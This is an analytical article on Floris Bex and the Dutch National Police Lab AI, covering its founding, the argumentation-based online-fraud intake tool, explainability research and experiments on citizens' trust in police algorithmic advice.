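# Floris Bex and the National Police Lab AI: its founding, research agenda and public claims

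## How the police lab came about and how it is organised

The National Police Lab AI (Nationaal Politielab AI, or NPAI) is a research partnership between the Dutch National Police and Dutch universities. It opened in January 2019. Its researchers, most of them PhD candidates, build AI systems for police work and study how officers and citizens respond to them. The partners aim to improve safety "in a socially, legally and ethically responsible manner", according to Utrecht University's web page *National Police Lab AI*. The computer scientist Floris Bex co-founded the lab and is its scientific director at Utrecht.

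### From criminal evidence to the police

Bex began studying AI at Utrecht in 1998, in a programme that mixed computer science with philosophy, cognitive science and linguistics. In his inaugural lecture, *AI & Recht*, Bex (2026) recalls that he always had to explain the subject at birthday parties. In 2005 Henry Prakken, a professor of AI and law, offered him a doctoral post at the law faculty in Groningen, warning him that nobody there worked on AI. Bex accepted and wrote his thesis on reasoning with criminal evidence. It examined the kinds of argument people build on a photograph or a witness statement, and the objections each kind invites.

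The Schiedam park murder was much in the news at the time. Police and prosecutors had made serious errors, and the wrong person had spent more than four years in prison. Bex and his colleagues wanted to know whether logic and AI could make reasoning about evidence more structured and help prevent such mistakes.

The ideas didn't work out as software. Complex criminal cases did not fit the logic, and the legal psychologist Peter van Koppen, one of Bex's own supervisors, called the group "schema builders" who drew simplified diagrams of how real people reason. By Bex's account, the ideas reached detectives and judges through course material for the police academy and new standards for how criminal courts justify their verdicts. He still wanted an AI system that would itself make a difference.

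He returned to Utrecht in 2014, this time to the computer science department. From 2018 he also held a chair in data science and the judiciary at Tilburg, which the Oost-Brabant district court and the Council for the Judiciary supported after seeing his work with the police. He has since given up that chair. Utrecht appointed him professor of "Innovation in Artificial Intelligence and Law" on 1 March 2025, according to Utrecht University's *Inaugural lecature of Prof. dr. Floris Bex*, and he gave the inaugural lecture on 20 March 2026. In Utrecht University's *Police and the judiciary should themselves take responsibility*, he explains that the post spans two faculties because anyone who builds AI for lawyers has to know how the law regulates AI, and vice versa.

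### Rules, patterns and arguments

Three technical ideas come up again and again in the lab's work.

Knowledge-based AI draws conclusions from rules and facts that people have written down. Bex's example is a tax rule: if you have income, you owe tax on it. If the system is told that somebody has an income, it concludes that this person owes tax, and anyone who doubts the result can look up the rule. In the 1980s there were great hopes that such "expert systems" would replace doctors and lawyers, but their work turned out to involve more than applying rules, and investors pulled out. The technique survived in tax software and similar programs, though hardly anyone calls it AI any more.

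(The naming still matters. In the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2019), a letter to the lower house of parliament, justice minister Ferd Grapperhaus reserved the word AI for systems that can to some degree learn and act by themselves, and put decision trees with fixed rules outside it. On that definition, hand-written legal rules, which are central to what Utrecht does, would not count as AI on their own.)

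A machine learning system finds statistical patterns in a large amount of data instead of following rules that people have written. Suppose the word "self-employed" appears in many tax returns that led to a high bill. The system learns the association and predicts a high bill for the next person who fills in "self-employed", without applying tax law. Unlike written rules, machine learning can handle photographs, speech and free text, which don't come in neat categories. Bex objects to using it for legal judgments on the grounds that judges reason, and that predicting an outcome from correlations is a different activity even when the prediction is right.

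Argumentation logic, the subject of Bex's thesis, is a refinement of the rule-based approach. Its rules have exceptions, and a conclusion holds only if its arguments survive the counterarguments. For example, a photograph that shows a suspect at the scene of a crime supports an argument that the suspect was there, and without a counterargument that conclusion stands. If somebody argues that the photograph is a fake, the conclusion no longer holds. If an examiner then shows that nobody has tampered with the image, the objection fails and the conclusion holds again. In general, an argument holds if every argument against it is defeated by some argument that holds. In classical logic, by contrast, a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when you add more, and contradictions are not allowed. Researchers in AI and law adopted argumentation logic because lawyers and detectives routinely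 deal with contradictory evidence.

Bex wants to combine machine learning with reasoning. In his October 2023 slides, *The National Police Lab AI*, Bex (2023) recommends machine learning for searching large, messy collections of text, images and speech, and reasoning for decisions in a restricted domain where laws and policy apply. He would use machine learning for what he calls "sensing" and argumentation to draw the conclusions.

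### Two beginnings

Bex came to the police through Ron Boelsma, who worked there as an "innovation broker". Boelsma believed well before the hype that AI would change police work, but he thought machine learning alone would lead to what he called "dumb AI" (*domme AI*), systems that predict crime from correlations without giving an explanation. He was interested in AI that made serious use of knowledge and whose reasoning people could inspect, which was more or less the subject of Bex's thesis. Bex calls this the first seed of the lab. This is his own account, given seven years after the lab opened, and Boelsma might emphasise different things.

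Some small projects with students followed, and then a large one, the online intake tool that advises people who think a web seller has cheated them. Work on it was under way by August 2016, when Bex, Bas Testerink and Joeri Peters presented a paper on online criminal complaints at a workshop in The Hague. Testerink finished his doctorate in 2017 and Bex hired him the same year. Utrecht University's *Making the Netherlands safer with artificial intelligence* describes him as the Police Lab's first postdoc, although the lab did not officially open until January 2019.

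Separately, in April 2017 the police agreed to work with the University of Amsterdam's Informatics Institute for at least four years (Blik op Nieuws, *Politie gaat samenwerking met UvA aan voor analyseren in beslag genomen data*, 2017). Three PhD candidates would study how to analyse the photos, texts and videos that investigators seize. Marcel Worring, the institute's director, said that his researchers had worked with the police for years, on child abuse among other things, but always in one-off projects.

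The software they had in mind would summarise a seized phone's contents at the push of a button and look for links between devices, such as two phones that had taken pictures close together at about the same time. This description comes from NL Times' *Dutch police, scientists team up for better smartphone data analysis* (2017), which drew on the newspaper Trouw and named different partners, the Hogeschool van Amsterdam (a university of applied sciences) and the national research centre for mathematics and computer science. Blik op Nieuws is more reliable on the partners, because it quotes Worring and later reports agree with it.

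This was machine learning, which Boelsma distrusted when it was used on its own. The two efforts could still coexist in one lab, because finding a photograph on a seized phone is a much more modest task than predicting who will commit a crime, and a detective can check the software's result by looking at the photograph.

The National Police Lab AI opened at Utrecht University in January 2019 and brought the two together. Security Management, a trade magazine, reported that day that three PhD candidates had been working in Amsterdam since early 2018, in what was then called the "Politielab Data Science", and that four more would start in Utrecht. Computable had reported the same numbers the day before. The lab joined the Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence (ICAI), a national network of labs that universities run with companies and public bodies.

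### What the police wanted from it

Theo van der Plas, who ran the police's programme for digitalisation and cybercrime, spoke for the force at both launches. He told Computable that AI "increases our operational striking power". At the Utrecht opening he pointed to the volume of data. Fingerprints had once been a breakthrough in detection, he said, and now investigators quickly have location data, images and sound as well. He said that there are connections between them, including across cases, but that somebody has to be able to make them. In 2017 he had also told Blik op Nieuws that working with a university is a good way to discover talent.

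Dutch police training did not cover data science or AI, so the force had to recruit graduates from outside and give them a short police course. Grapperhaus told parliament this in February 2020, when he answered 82 questions from members about AI at the police in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2020).

He had given a further reason two months earlier, in his Tweede Kamer letter. He wrote that the police should not depend too much on outside suppliers, partly because the techniques they use have to be open to audit where possible. Most ready-made products, he said, did not show how they got from a text to a piece of advice. A force with its own experts could build systems that did, and would also be better placed to investigate criminals who use AI.

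Grapperhaus called the lab a "structural" partnership of several years, but told members of parliament that its funding came from one-off money for digitalisation and cybercrime. They had asked how much he had budgeted for the lab, and he named no sum. He said he would look at more permanent funding if the lab proved useful to the police.

### One thesis, two workplaces

Bex considers the lab special because its researchers work at the police and at a university at the same time. A typical PhD candidate has a part-time job with the force and spends the rest of the week on a doctorate. According to ICAI's *Police AI Lab*, candidates do the police half of their work with innovation teams in Driebergen and Amsterdam. When the lab opened, the police also paired each candidate with experienced officers.

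Security Management wrote that the candidates were police employees, while Computable wrote that most of them were.

Testerink sees Daphne Odekerken, who took over the intake tool he had first developed, as a model of how the lab's research should work. He told Utrecht University that she did fundamental research on a practical question and, because she is also a programmer, could turn the results into something the police could use. Police staff can also become researchers at the lab. Evelien van der Laan was already a data researcher at the police when she started a doctorate there in 2025 on bias in the datasets behind police AI, according to Utrecht University's *Two new PhD candidates start at AI Labs*.

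Members of parliament asked how the lab's scientific character would be protected, given that its researchers study their own employer. Grapperhaus pointed to the two scientific directors, who help guard the standards. The lab's scientists publish in academic journals, but the agreement with the universities lets the police hold back a publication if it would reveal police tactics or endanger state security. This power is narrower than a general veto, but the police judge what counts as a tactic, and Tweede Kamer members were given no description of an outside check on that judgment. The lab has still published a good deal, and ICAI's Utrecht page, *Police AI Lab*, lists 57 publications.

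### Who does what, and who was there

On paper, the universities divide the work by technique. Utrecht works on dialogue systems, reasoning with legal arguments and crime scenarios, and combining rule-based and learning systems. Amsterdam worked on machine learning for photos, text and video. Delft works on simulation and optimisation. In one Delft project, researchers use knowledge of the roads and of how suspects behave to predict the escape routes of fleeing robbery suspects, so that dispatchers know where to send cars to intercept them.

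The division was never strict, as several Utrecht candidates work on machine learning, including Marcel Robeer and Elize Herrewijnen, who develop ways to explain its results, and Dennis Craandijk, who has tested whether neural networks can learn the principles of argumentation logic.

It is unclear whether Delft was a founding partner. In his 2026 lecture Bex says that "we" set up the lab in 2019 with the police, the University of Amsterdam and Delft University of Technology. The reports from January 2019 mention only Utrecht and Amsterdam, as do the report of a 2019 lecture, Bex (2019), in *Artificiële intelligentie in de praktijk*, and Grapperhaus in February 2020, who added that the police occasionally worked with other universities. Since these four accounts date from the time and Bex's lecture came seven years later, Delft most likely became a partner after February 2020. It was certainly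 a partner before Amsterdam left, because an earlier version of ICAI's *Police AI Lab* lists all three universities.

The number of PhD candidates at the start is equally uncertain. The figures in the news reports add up to seven, but Bex's 2023 slides give nine for 2019, and in the 2026 lecture he said six. The group could easily have grown from seven in January to nine by December. Six is harder to explain, unless Bex left out someone without a police contract. Seven is the safest figure for the opening, although both outlets may have worked from the same press release.

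The lab has grown. Bex counted 22 PhD candidates in 2023, about a third of them from outside computer science and AI, working in public management, media studies and law. These candidates joined because the lab had decided to evaluate AI as well as build it, which meant studying citizens' trust, public values and the legal framework. In 2026 he spoke of "more than twenty", a good number of whom had already finished, so that figure seems to be a running total. Utrecht University's *Members National Policelab AI* lists eleven candidates and three senior researchers, including Testerink and Odekerken, for the Utrecht branch alone.

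The University of Amsterdam left in September 2024, according to ICAI and to *Police AI Lab*, a page from Mondai, the AI centre on the Delft campus. The page adds only that the lab "now operates independently", which is ambiguous. No partner appears to have published a reason for the departure. The 2017 agreement was for at least four years and Amsterdam stayed well past that, so the dates are as consistent with the agreement simply running out as with a falling-out.

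Some web pages are out of date. Utrecht University's *Responsible AI for the police of the future* lists the police, Utrecht and Delft as the partners, but another of the university's pages still presents Worring as co-director, and Bex's personal site still describes a partnership with Amsterdam and omits Delft.

Some contact continued after the departure. Worring leads AI4Intelligence, a project on turning seized data into evidence that will stand up in court, and the Utrecht police lab is one of the partners. The Dutch research council funded the project in 2022, with five PhD positions and additional money from the police (University of Amsterdam, *AI4Intelligence project granted*, 2022).

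## Reasoning with legal rules: the online-fraud intake tool

When the police launched the intake tool in 2019, they were receiving about 42,000 reports a year of fraud in online buying and selling. In roughly 10,000 of these cases, an officer studied the report and found no crime, according to Security Management's *Hulp bij onlineaangifte internetoplichting*. For example, dozens of people reported a web shop that had sold air conditioners during a heatwave and never delivered them. The shop's supplier in China had let it down, and it had not set out to deceive anyone, so this was a breach of contract and not a police matter. Many other reports left out facts the police needed, so staff had to ask the sender for them.

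The tool is meant to help with both problems. It asks citizens for missing facts and then advises them whether to file a report. Odekerken (2024) reports in her doctoral thesis, *Arguing with incomplete information*, that the tool had been used more than 300,000 times since its launch. Bex also uses it as his main example of how to build AI for legal work, so it is a good case for testing his argument.

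### Why write the rules down

Bex (2024) says in *AI, Law and beyond* that legal decisions must be transparent, open to challenge and in line with the law. If the police tell a woman that she is not the victim of a crime, she should be able to see which condition her case failed to meet, so that she can dispute the decision.

Even if complaints about air conditioners rarely turn out to be fraud, the type of product is not a legal ground for sending a complainant away, and she can't do much to dispute a correlation that may be real.

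Bex's last premise is that in some areas the rules already exist. Article 326 of the Dutch Criminal Code defines fraud, police policy fills in the details, and the subject is narrow enough for people to write all of this down as rules with exceptions. He questions why anyone should learn correlations in such a case. Machine learning is then needed only to process what citizens write in their own words.

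Odekerken adds that a system for the police should be cautious, meaning that it can hold back a conclusion while information is missing. She therefore uses a sceptical version of argumentation logic, which accepts no more arguments than it has to.

The claim about correlations is the weak point. It is convincing for a system that outputs only a label, such as "not fraud". But a language model also writes out a legal argument, and language models reason far better now than in June 2023, when Bex gave the address on which *AI, Law and beyond* is based. If a model can apply Article 326 to the facts and go through the exceptions, it is no longer obvious that it offers only a correlation.

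In his 2026 inaugural lecture, Bex imagines asking ChatGPT whether to report a seller after paying for a parcel that never came. The answer looks like polished legal advice, but he says the model does no legal weighing to produce it. The model predicts the most likely answer, so its advice may rest on case law that doesn't exist or on American fraud law. He concludes that a model must be given knowledge of Dutch law and grasp the logic of legal argument.

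This argument is only partly convincing. Knowing that a model works by prediction doesn't tell us how often its advice is wrong. The lecture includes one example of ChatGPT getting a legal question wrong, which isn't enough to establish an error rate. A better test would be to have case workers grade a current model and the intake tool on the same complaints, but Bex cites no such comparison. Pasting Article 326 and the police policy into the model's instructions might also keep it from relying on American law, without any argumentation logic.

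Work in Bex's own group makes his distinction between predicting and reasoning less clear. If Craandijk's neural networks can reliably identify which arguments hold in a diagram of arguments that attack each other, then a system that learned from examples can follow the logic. Utrecht University's *Data-driven police work* describes another project at the lab, which tries to turn what a machine learning model has learned into explicit arguments, partly with language models.

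The strongest argument for the intake tool over a language model is that any reason the tool gives for its advice is part of the computation that produced the advice. The justification that a language model writes may have little to do with how it reached its answer. This difference matters to someone who wants to challenge the advice, even if the language model is right just as often.

### From free text to legal rules

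A citizen describes what happened in a free-text box on an online form. The tool searches the text for basic observations, such as "the complainant paid" or "the product did not arrive". It then shows them on a separate screen, where the citizen can correct mistakes.

Bex had expected to need machine learning for this step. Marijn Schraagen, a researcher in his group, tried methods for recognising names in the complaints and the relations between them. Bex calls the results acceptable, but the deployed tool mainly uses regular expressions, hand-written patterns that match particular strings of text. A pattern might match "I" followed closely by "paid" or "transferred".

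People wrote most of the tool by hand, although Bex presents it as a combination of rules and machine learning. Its success is therefore good evidence that explicit rules work for this problem, but much weaker evidence for combining them with machine learning. At the launch, Van der Plas, the police's programme director, said that the system learns from what citizens enter, under police supervision, to ask better questions and give better answers (quoted in Medemblik Actueel, a local news site). But in the design that Odekerken describes, people write both the text patterns and the legal rules, so the system has little to learn except perhaps the order of its questions.

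The observations go into the legal model. Under Article 326, fraud means misleading somebody through false contact details, deceptive tricks or an accumulation of lies. Odekerken and her colleagues worked out the rules with specialists from the police's fraud centre and the Public Prosecution Service. The 43 rules connect seven possible outcomes to 15 facts that a citizen can be asked about. The outcomes include accepting the complaint, passing it to a human expert, treating it as a civil matter and rejecting it.

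The conditions for fraud were fairly easy to write down, but the exceptions were harder. The police want people to wait at least five days after the promised delivery date before reporting a seller. When the team later extended the rules to attempted fraud, where the buyer recognizes the scam before paying, the experts found it hard to decide whether that buyer should still have to wait five days. Without a background in logic, they also found it hard to see how a new exception would affect the other rules. Odekerken's team built a screen that shows the effect of each added fact, and went through sample cases with the experts one by one. Bex's premise that the rules already exist holds for the statute, but some of the exceptions had to be worked out along the way.

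### The missing bicycle

The working example in Bex's 2023 slides is a made-up complaint. A buyer saw a bicycle on eBay, and the seller said he lived far away and would send it. The buyer paid in good faith but received nothing, then saw on Facebook that the seller lived nearby.

In the simplified legal model on the slides, a case is presumably fraud if the buyer paid, the seller did not send the product and the seller used deception. A false location or a false website counts as deception. The tool infers that the seller did not send the product if nothing arrived and the buyer has waited long enough. The model makes an exception for delivery failures, because the seller did send a parcel that the postal company lost.

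The tool takes three observations from the text: the buyer paid, the location was false and nothing arrived. (A hand-written pattern could easily miss the false location, because finding it requires combining two sentences. The buyer would then have to add it on the correction screen or in answer to a question.) It is still open whether the buyer waited, whether there was a delivery failure and whether the website was false.

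Asking about the website is now pointless. The answer could only help to establish deception, and the false location has already done that, whether or not the website was genuine.

The useful question is whether the buyer waited. If not, the tool can't infer that the seller failed to send the bicycle, and without that inference there is no argument for fraud. Whether the delivery failed can then no longer change the outcome. The sample advice on the slides is against filing a report at this point, "since you did not wait for at least 5 days".

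If the buyer did wait, there is an argument for fraud, but a delivery failure would defeat it, so the tool has to ask about that next. If there was no failure, the conclusion is fraud and the buyer should file a report.

The tool could also have asked about the delivery failure first, because a "yes" would have ruled out fraud immediately. Bex starts with the waiting because the exception has no argument to defeat until the buyer has waited.

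The sample advice gives a reason that the buyer can check, as Bex wants. But it also states that this is not a case of fraud, which is too strong, because the seller may well be a fraudster. The buyer has not waited as long as police policy requires, and a better message would state that.

### When to stop asking

Three open yes-or-no questions allow eight possible sets of answers. Only two sets lead to a conclusion of fraud, those where the buyer waited and the delivery did not fail, whatever the answer about the website. Once the buyer says "no" to waiting, four sets remain and none leads to that conclusion.

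A conclusion is stable when no further information could change it. Odekerken, Testerink and Bex (2019) introduced this idea in *A method for efficient argument-based inquiry* to decide when a system can stop asking questions. Until the conclusion is stable, the tool looks for relevant questions, meaning those whose answers could help make it stable.

Eight sets of answers are easy to check, but the real tool has 15 askable facts. At any point in the conversation, each of them can be true, false or still unknown, which gives 3^15, or 14,348,907, combinations. Some of these contradict themselves. For example, somebody who never ordered a package can't have received a fake proof of delivery. Excluding these leaves 5,443,200, but every new question can triple that number.

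Checking the combinations one by one would therefore become very slow as the set of rules grows. In *Approximating Stability for Applied Argument-based Inquiry*, Odekerken, Bex and colleagues (2022) describe the problem as coNP-complete. Roughly, this means that it is easy to confirm that a conclusion is not stable if you are given a set of answers that changes it. Confirming that it is stable requires ruling out every such set, and no known method does this quickly for all possible sets of rules. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no such method exists.

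The team developed an approximation algorithm that tracks which verdicts are still possible for each statement and rule, working up from the askable facts to the conclusion without going through the combinations themselves. Odekerken's chapter in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2022) describes the method as sound but not complete, meaning that every conclusion it reports as stable is stable, but it sometimes misses one. This suits the police because the tool never stops too early and at worst asks an unnecessary question.

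The method is also fast. Odekerken tested it on 160,000 randomly generated states of the fraud model, and it took 1.7 milliseconds on average, regardless of how many facts were unknown.

The approximation may no longer be necessary. *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information* (Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2025) presents the first exact algorithms for this kind of logic. On real police data, they check for stability about as fast as the approximation does. Finding the relevant questions is harder in theory, but the exact method is fast enough to do that on a live website too.

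### What the figures are worth

The published results come from an internal police evaluation, which Bex summarises in a footnote without giving a sample size. The tool's advice matched what case workers would recommend about 90% of the time. The time per complaint fell from around two hours to a quarter of an hour, and users rated the tool above 4 out of 5.

The 90% is less impressive than it sounds. On the launch figures, about 32,000 of 42,000 reports concerned a possible crime, so a tool that advised everybody to file would have agreed with the case workers about 76% of the time. The intake tool is clearly better than that. Telling a victim not to file is a worse mistake than letting through a report that an officer later sets aside, but the footnote doesn't separate the two within the remaining 10%.

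Bex puts the number of reports at 60,000 a year. Saving 1.75 hours on each would save 105,000 hours a year, equivalent to about 60 full-time jobs. The tool's advice would differ from a case worker's in about 6,000 cases a year. His slides give "40,000+" reports, which would lower the estimates to about 70,000 hours and 4,000 cases. These illustrative estimates all assume that the evaluation was representative.

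They also assume that the hours are police staff's working hours, which the footnote doesn't make clear. Some of the time saved could be the citizen's. According to *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, the tool's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, filling in the form may take people slightly longer than before, but they often no longer have to log in again later to answer follow-up questions. It is plausible that staff save time too, since Bex cites a study by Carlos Soares which found that the tool collects much of the information staff used to request separately.

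The user rating is the least informative of the three results, because people can be happy with clear, polite advice and most of them cannot tell whether it was correct.

### Questions from parliament

Justice minister Grapperhaus used the tool as an example of police AI in his 2019 letter to the Tweede Kamer. He explained that the developers had built separate parts for extracting facts from the text, making the legal assessment and choosing the next question. Otherwise, he wrote, the result would have been "one big black box", with the lack of transparency he saw in most ready-made products.

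Members of parliament asked how the parts could be separate when they obviously depend on each other. Grapperhaus replied that the legal assessment works the same way however the tool obtained its facts, so the police can test each part on its own (Tweede Kamer). This is a fair answer, but if the extraction wrongly records that the buyer hasn't paid, the legal part will give the wrong advice even though its reasoning is correct. The separation makes such a mistake easier to find, and the citizen has the best chance of catching it, on the correction screen.

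Utrecht University's *Prof. dr. F.J. (Floris) Bex* describes a police-funded project on handling reports in which the modules pass each other only the information they need. Another reason for the design is that it protects privacy and lets the police introduce the modules gradually and connect them to older systems. It also fits Testerink's research on dialogues in which separate programs exchange arguments under fixed rules.

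Members cited the consumer programme TROS Radar and asked whether it was true that the police told more than half of the people who had been cheated to find a lawyer, and refused their reports on the grounds that these were civil matters. They also asked whether AI would turn this into a "festival of errors squared" if human judgment already worked so badly.

Grapperhaus neither confirmed nor denied the figure. He said that citizens often can't tell fraud from breach of contract, and that the tool points them to the route with the best chance of success. The advice is not binding. People can end the conversation at any time and file a report without affecting how the police treat it. He added that the police only take up cases in which there may be a crime, and that the tool informs users that it is automated.

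People have the right to ignore the advice, but this safeguard only protects those who use it. In a controlled experiment with more than 1,700 participants, many dropped their report after the system advised against filing, so if the system wrongly gave that advice, some victims would probably not report the fraud.

The Algorithm Register lists the tool as in use, in an entry that the police last changed in November 2025. According to the entry, citizens can always file a report, and the police process every report regardless of the tool's advice. Because the tool works only in Dutch and only online, the police asked the research institute TNO to study whether people could understand and use it, and followed its recommendations on language and design. The field for an impact assessment is empty. The tool is listed under "other algorithms" and not under "impactful algorithms", a category that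 includes a set of smart traffic lights.

### Web shops, where there are no rules

A neighbouring project addresses a problem where Bex's premise about existing rules doesn't hold. Police analysts have to decide whether a web shop that people have complained about is fraudulent, but no law defines what makes a shop fraudulent, so they go by experience. The stakes are higher than in the intake tool, because a shop they classify as fraudulent goes offline, and one they clear can join a list of trusted shops that the intake process uses.

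The classifier downloads the shop's pages and picks out features such as the address, the bank account and any quality-mark logo. According to the slides, machine learning plays a part in this step. Rules then turn the features into reasons for or against the shop. For example, if the site displays a quality mark but the organisation behind the mark has no record of the shop, the logo is presumably fake. An analyst who checks the page and finds no logo can overrule that conclusion.

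The system gets from such reasons to a verdict by comparing the shop with earlier cases, much as a judge follows precedent. In Odekerken's example, analysts judged a shop fraudulent because it had no terms and conditions and had drawn some complaints, although it offered safe payment. A new shop also has no terms and conditions, but it offers no safe payment and has drawn many complaints. It is worse on every point that differs, so it should get the same verdict. A verdict can also be stable, meaning that no missing fact could change it, and the analyst can then stop investigating.

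Odekerken's later chapter in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024) applies the same algorithms to two more police tools: one that helps officers tell similar types of crime apart and a flexible to-do list.

The evaluation of the web shop classifier was informal. Bex reports in his slides that it was 90% accurate on fraudulent shops, but the slides include no figure for honest shops that it wrongly flagged. The analysts found it useful but said they would have to change how they worked. One said, "I have to check the website myself anyway." This check limits how much time the classifier can save, but it is worthwhile because the decision can take a business offline.

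## Explaining AI output, and testing whether explanations help

What makes a good explanation depends on who needs it. An analyst who checks every web shop anyway can manage without a good explanation of the classifier's output. People whom the intake tool advises not to report a seller usually need one, because they don't know the legal criteria and have little else to judge the advice by. The lab's researchers also use "explainable" to mean at least three different things.

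The most familiar kind of explanation gives reasons for a single output. It serves the complainant, the officer who has to act on a recommendation, and the defence lawyer. Bex imagines a lawyer asking why an algorithm marked one message out of 10,000 as probably written by her client. An error rate for the whole system wouldn't answer her question, because she has to dispute this particular message.

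Developers and auditors need insight into the model as a whole. The explanation for every output a developer checks can be sensible even if the model makes far more mistakes on texts with spelling errors. That pattern is visible only across many cases.

The police can also be open about how they use AI, such as whether an officer reviews the output and which rules the force has to follow. This openness is for the general public, journalists, regulators and politicians. In *Trust and transparency in algorithmic governance* (2025), the public administration scholar Esther Nieuwenhuizen argues that researchers have concentrated on explainable algorithms and accessible source code and neglected the organisations and institutions around them.

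### Rule-based systems need explaining too

Bex disputes the common assumption that knowledge-based AI is explainable by nature because anyone can look up its rules. The intake tool has 43 rules, and a complete account of its reasoning would be accurate but nearly useless to someone who wants to know whether to report a seller. The designers have to choose which part of the reasoning to show that person, and many choices are defensible.

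Bex and his colleague AnneMarie Borg defined several types of explanation for why a system accepts or doesn't accept a conclusion. One type identifies the missing observation, as in the advice to the bicycle buyer who had not waited.

*Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) applies a more selective kind of explanation, which answers "why this and not that?", to a simplified model for judging web shops. In this model, a complaint counts against a shop unless the complainant withdraws it, but the withdrawal makes no difference if the police already know the shop's owner. A suspicious web address also counts against the shop unless the chamber of commerce currently lists its address.

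Suppose a web shop has a suspicious address, the chamber of commerce doesn't list it, and the police know its owner. The complainant has withdrawn the complaint, but the system still concludes that the shop is fraudulent. An analyst who wonders why the withdrawal didn't clear the shop only needs to hear that the police know the owner. A colleague who expected the shop to be registered needs to hear that it isn't. Both explanations are true, but neither would help the other analyst.

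Even a well-chosen explanation may fail if people don't reason according to the logic behind it. In the earlier photograph example, the objection no longer counts once the examiner has found no tampering, but a person may well remain a little suspicious. The cognitive scientist Roos Scheffers studies whether the group's logics match how people argue and reason, and published an empirical study of such explanations with Bex and Borg in 2024. Bex mentions her work in his 2026 lecture but doesn't give any results.

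### Why is this message "paid"?

Machine learning output is harder to explain, because there is no written rule to point to. The police can use text classification to search millions of intercepted messages, or to find facts in citizens' reports. Bex gives the example of a model that sorts messages into "paid" and "not paid".

In 2021, Elize Herrewijnen and colleagues developed a method in which the model itself produces a rationale by highlighting sentences. It highlights "I paid him in good faith" in a message classified as "paid", and "I haven't transferred the money yet" in one classified as "not paid". Whole sentences are easier to judge than single words, since "paid" on its own could come from "I never paid".

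Bex calls these rationales faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model relied on, which is a stricter standard than sounding convincing. People can also mark rationales by hand, a practice Herrewijnen and colleagues surveyed in 2024, but the sentence a person chooses may not be the one that determined the model's output. One of the lab's projects aims for explanations that are understandable, useful and truthful, according to its description in Utrecht University's *Responsible and transparent AI*. These goals can conflict, because the true reason for an output may be a pattern that makes no sense to people.

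In 2021, Marcel Robeer, Bex and Ad Feelders instead generated counterfactuals. Their method changes "I paid him" to "I did not pay him", which changes the classification to "not paid". The new text reads naturally, and the reader can see what changed.

A counterfactual can still make a crude model look good. Suppose a model reacts only to the word "not". It would respond correctly to the change above, but it would also classify "I did not hesitate and paid him" as "not paid". A developer would need many varied examples to find this flaw.

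*The Explabox* (2024) describes Robeer's toolkit for such testing. The toolkit works with any text classifier and lets data scientists explore the data, examine the model's errors, explain its outputs, and test what it is sensitive to. For example, they can add spelling mistakes, replace Dutch names with English ones, or change every pronoun to "she/her". None of these changes affects whether somebody paid, so if the model's accuracy drops when Jan becomes John, it has learned something about names that it should not be using.

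The tests only cover the changes a developer thinks of trying, and a model that gives consistent answers may still be wrong. The toolkit also doesn't define how large a difference between groups is acceptable. Utrecht University's *An AI toolkit for uncovering hidden biases in police algorithms* describes Robeer's software as a tool that helps police officers check for unfairness. But using Explabox requires writing Python code, so most officers would need a data scientist to run it for them.

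According to his Utrecht University profile, Robeer has also developed Global Causal Analysis, which shows how features related to the task, fairness and robustness affect a model's overall behaviour. He called his doctoral thesis *Beyond Trust*.

In 2025 Joeri Peters, Bex and Henry Prakken published *Justifying black-box predictions with domain knowledge*. According to Bex, Peters combines machine learning with arguments based on knowledge of the field. For a message classified as "paid", such an argument might be that the sender quotes a transaction number, and people who quote one have usually paid.

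An argument like this can support a prediction without showing how the model reached it. That may be enough for an officer, who mainly wants to know whether the message is evidence of payment. It is less useful to a developer looking for a fault in the model, and the defence lawyer would still not know why the software picked out her client's message.

### Citizens and the advice not to report

Bex's claim that explanations increase citizens' trust comes from two experiments, with 717 and 1,005 participants, that he carried out with Nieuwenhuizen, Albert Meijer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen. Participants entered a fraud report in a mock version of the intake tool, which advised them not to make it official. The researchers randomly varied the explanation, asked participants how much they trusted the advice, and let them decide whether to file an official report anyway. According to Bex, 40–60%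 of those given no explanation still filed one, compared with 20–35% of those who received an explanation.

This effect is large, but its cause is less clear. The first experiment compared a procedural explanation of how the system arrives at its advice, a justification of the particular advice, and a combination of the two. The journal article on both experiments, *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025), reports that any explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the advice. It suggests that citizens may be responding to the government's effort to explain itself, whatever the explanation contains.

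Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police* instead reports that a justification had a substantial effect and a procedural explanation only a small one. The journal article deserves more weight, and it agrees with the earlier summary in *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2021), which reported little variation between the types of explanation.

If the journal article is right, the experiments give little support to Bex's case for written rules. He argues that explanations matter for trust and that only a system like the intake tool can base them on law and policy. But if a general description of the procedure builds about as much trust as legal reasons do, the police could get the same benefit from a system that gives none. The better argument for legal reasons is that citizens can dispute them.

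The second experiment tested whether it helps to tell people how they can get the outcome they want. Doing so had a limited effect on trust.

The researchers also measured trust directly, so their conclusion doesn't depend only on how many people followed the advice. But following advice is a poor measure of trust when the explanation contains new information. Someone who learns that she has to wait five days may drop her report because it is premature, whether or not she trusts the system.

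A bigger problem is that every participant received the same recommendation, so the experiments can't show whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad. Suppose the real tool wrongly advised 100 victims not to report, and they reacted like the participants. Without an explanation, 40 to 60 of them would report anyway, but with one, only 20 to 35 would, which means the police would receive roughly 20 to 25 fewer justified reports.

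The police asked Nieuwenhuizen to apply her findings, and she rewrote every message in which the live tool advises against reporting. Each now gives a specific reason, for example that the person has not waited long enough or that the police system lists the web shop as trustworthy.

Before the change, 72% of people who received this advice reported anyway. Utrecht University compares this with 9.4% of those who received a justification in the experiment. The comparison is too optimistic, since even participants who received no explanation filed less often than real complainants who received the old messages, probably because the participants had not lost any money. The 9.4% is also well below Bex's 20–35%, and neither he nor the university explains the difference. Nieuwenhuizen said that the following months would show how well the new messages worked in practice, but Bex cites only the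 experiments in his 2026 lecture.

Openness about the wider system seems to increase trust less. Nieuwenhuizen, Trehan and Porumbescu studied institutional transparency and predictive policing in a Dutch survey experiment published in 2025. According to Bex's summary, new legislation such as the EU's AI Act does not by itself increase citizens' trust.

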